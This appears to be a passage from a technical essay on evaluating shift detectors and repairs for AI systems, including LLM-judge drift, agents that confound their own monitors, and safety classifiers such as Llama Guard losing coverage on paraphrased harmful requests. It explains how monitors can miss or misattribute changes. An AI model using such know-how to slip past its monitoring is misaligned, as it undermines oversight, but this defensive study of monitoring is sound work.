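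The betting test's threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose the calendar assistant starts with an imaginary balance of $1, which each failed booking multiplies by 2.8 and each successful one by 0.8. If 10% of bookings fail, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,

so the balance isn't expected to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches $20 to 1/20, or 5%, however long the assistant keeps checking. If the failure rate starts at 40% instead, the balance typically reaches $20 after about 11 bookings. In Li's version, the size of each bet depends on earlier results. With five grading criteria, two directions of change and a 10% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 5 × 2/0.1 = 100, known before any data arrive.

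The guarantee depends on the baseline. Li computed it from the judge's original grades on all 200 anchors, but it would be less exact if the judge graded the same answer differently each time. In Leong's simulations of another betting test, false alarms occurred on at most 0.8% of streams when the baseline was known, and on up to 4.5% when it came from 500 sampled scores. Two false alarms in 60 streams are compatible with a rate of up to about 11.5%, so the experiment alone can't confirm that the rate stays below 10%.

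The betting test won't always be the best choice. Leong withdrew an earlier claim that such a test was better than the KS detector at finding weak shifts. The betting test had used 500 scores as its reference and the KS detector only 100. With the same 500 scores, the KS detector's threshold fell from 0.292 to 0.187. When 30% of the later prompts were shifted, the detector now found the shift in all ten streams instead of four, and did so faster than the betting test.

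### Settings chosen with the shifted data in view

Hindsight can affect a detector's other settings as well as its threshold. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, a detector for two similar models, TabICL and TabPFN, the tabular model in Wu and colleagues' experiments. CALD briefly trains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while still predicting a few known examples correctly. If the model can easily do both, the new batch is probably unlike the old data. The statistic is the model's error on the known examples after this training, and a low value triggers the alarm.

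The threshold is the 5th percentile from K batches without a shift. If the settings are fixed in advance and the batches come from the same source, the false-alarm chance for one new batch is at most

0.05 + 1/(K + 1),

or about 7% with the 50 batches used here. For the main results, however, Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each model and dataset, and the choice used data with a known shift. Their rule tried a learning rate and rejected it unless the error was usually lower on shifted batches than on unshifted ones. It therefore favoured settings that already worked on the shift that CALD was supposed to discover. A company waiting for an unknown change can't do this.

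The researchers state that the guarantee doesn't cover these results. They also ran CALD with one fixed learning rate and report similar average detection, with false-alarm rates close to the theoretical limit. The selection apparently made little difference here, but nobody could have known that without running the fixed-rate version.

Choosing between models after the test has a larger effect. On seven datasets where the shift did little or no harm to accuracy, CALD with TabPFN correctly raised no alarm on 47% of batches on average, and CALD with TabICL on 57%. Taking the better of the two for each dataset, as part of the researchers' summary does, raises the figure to 68%. A company can't choose this way, because it has to commit to one model before it knows which changes will come.

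These results also show that "false alarm" can mean an alarm when nothing has changed or an alarm when the change is harmless. The guarantee covers only the first kind. On bank marketing calls made before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the data changed but accuracy fell by only 4.4 percentage points, within the margin that the researchers treat as noise. CALD raised an alarm on at least 98% of those batches. The tester should decide before the test whether the user wants to know about every change or only about harmful ones, because that determines whether such alarms are mistakes.

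### Fixing the rule instead of the number

One objection is that fixed thresholds go out of date. When Leong tested the KS detector on a mixture of harmless prompts that included creative writing, code and longer conversations, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%, whereas keeping the registered threshold would have made the detector nearly useless.

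But a tester can fix the rule for changing the threshold instead of the threshold itself. The plan might require the calendar company to recalculate the threshold every month from the last 1,000 batches that an independent check found normal. It would then change with the data, but nobody could adjust it to suit a particular result.

Li's main monitor, which watches the product, has a rule of this kind for deciding how often to pay for an expensive judge. A cheap model grades every item, and the monitor asks the expensive judge more often as evidence of a problem builds up:

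chance of asking = p + (1 − p) × (evidence so far / alarm threshold),

where p is the minimum chance and the fraction can't exceed 1. With p = 0.02, the chance is 51% when the evidence is halfway to the threshold. The sampling rate changes constantly, yet the false-alarm guarantee still holds, because the rule uses only past evidence and was fixed beforehand.

An update rule can also hide a slow change. Suppose the assistant's failure rate rises by half a percentage point each week and its detector compares each week with the one four weeks earlier. After a year, the rate has risen from 10% to 36%, but the detector has never measured a difference of more than two points. A tester should therefore include some gradual shifts, and the detector should keep an old reference alongside the moving one.

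The anchors can also become outdated. If the company changes what it considers a good answer, the old human grades no longer show whether the judge is right. Li recommends regrading the anchors periodically. A plan should set the dates or conditions for regrading in advance, since new grades also reset the baseline.

### When the agent changes its own data

Many detectors assume that observations are exchangeable as long as nothing changes, meaning that their order carries no information. A learning agent breaks this assumption even if its tools stay the same, because it has more experience when it makes later bookings.

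Suppose the calendar assistant fails 30% of its bookings in the first month. To keep the false-alarm chance near 5% over 200 checks, the detector needs a threshold of 14 failures out of 20. The assistant then learns, and its failure rate falls to 10%. When a tool change later raises the rate to 40%, the detector takes about 3,100 bookings on average to raise an alarm. With a threshold of eight, which suits the improved assistant, it would take 34.

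The agent's own learning can also cause false alarms. If the assistant starts checking every booking with a second call, a detector that counts tool calls may report a change in the tool. If the assistant responds by deleting its notes, it will fail more often, and the extra failures could set off another alarm. Testing a detector on recordings from a frozen agent would miss this loop, so the no-shift streams should include some in which the agent learns and acts on the detector's alarms.

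One solution is to watch something that the agent can't affect. In Li's design, changes to the product can't alter the anchors, so only a change in the judge can shift their grades. The calendar company could run the same ten test calls every morning, without involving the assistant. If a call that worked yesterday fails today, the assistant's learning isn't the reason. These calls will miss changes to anything they don't use, such as a new approval step for a kind of meeting they don't book.

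### Detection without repair

An alarm is useful only if it leads to the right repair. In one of Li's tests on assistant answers, the judge began grading more harshly while the product stayed the same. With only 50 anchors, graded after every 20th item, the system detected a problem in all 60 runs but attributed it to the product in 48 of them. A team that acted on those 48 results would have rolled back an unchanged product. With 200 anchors, graded after every fifth item, the system correctly attributed the problem to the judge in all 60 runs.

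The right repair can also fail to help. After an alarm, Leong's system tries to make the safety classifier suitably cautious again by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new prompts. The classifier can answer "harmful", "harmless" or, when unsure, both. Coverage is the share of prompts for which its answer includes the correct label, and the target is 90%. The table shows coverage when the new prompts are paraphrased harmful requests.

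| Classifier | Before the shift | After, without repair | After, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

The repair ran for all four classifiers but helped only DeBERTa. For the other three, the weighting step separated old examples from new prompts so easily that it gave every old example the minimum weight, and the adjustment had almost no effect. Nothing crashed, so a log would record four alarms followed by four completed repairs. Simplifying the data before the weighting step fixed this for two of the classifiers on another kind of shift, raising coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

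Even those figures don't prove full recovery, because Leong didn't measure how often the repaired classifiers gave both answers. A classifier that always answers "harmful or harmless" has 100% coverage but is useless. Similarly, a repair could make the calendar assistant ask the user to confirm every booking, so a test of repair has to count these extra questions as well as the failures.

Adaptation can also worsen a model's results. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of TabPFN that its developers had trained to cope with changing data. Every shift that had harmed the ordinary model still harmed this one, and on three datasets the results became measurably worse. The researchers suggest putting a detector ahead of such a model, partly to catch damage from the adaptation.

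To score detection and repair separately, a tester can copy the calendar assistant just before a tool change and give each copy different help. These results are invented:

| Help given to the copy | Correct bookings out of the next 100 |
|---|---|
| No detector and no repair | 55 |
| Its own detector and its own repair | 68 |
| An alarm at the exact moment of the change, and its own repair | 76 |
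| Correct notes for the new tool | 88 |

The assistant loses 8 bookings because its alarm comes late and another 12 because its repair is incomplete. A better detector could recover at most those 8 bookings, so the developers should probably work on the repair first. If an old version of the tool returns, the assistant's memory may already contain the correct notes, and the timing of the return will affect both losses.

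The tester should also trigger the repair in a copy whose tool hasn't changed. If that copy's score falls from 88 to 79, each false alarm loses about nine bookings. If a lower threshold saved four bookings per real change by raising the alarm earlier, it would be worth using only if it caused fewer than four extra false alarms for every nine real changes.
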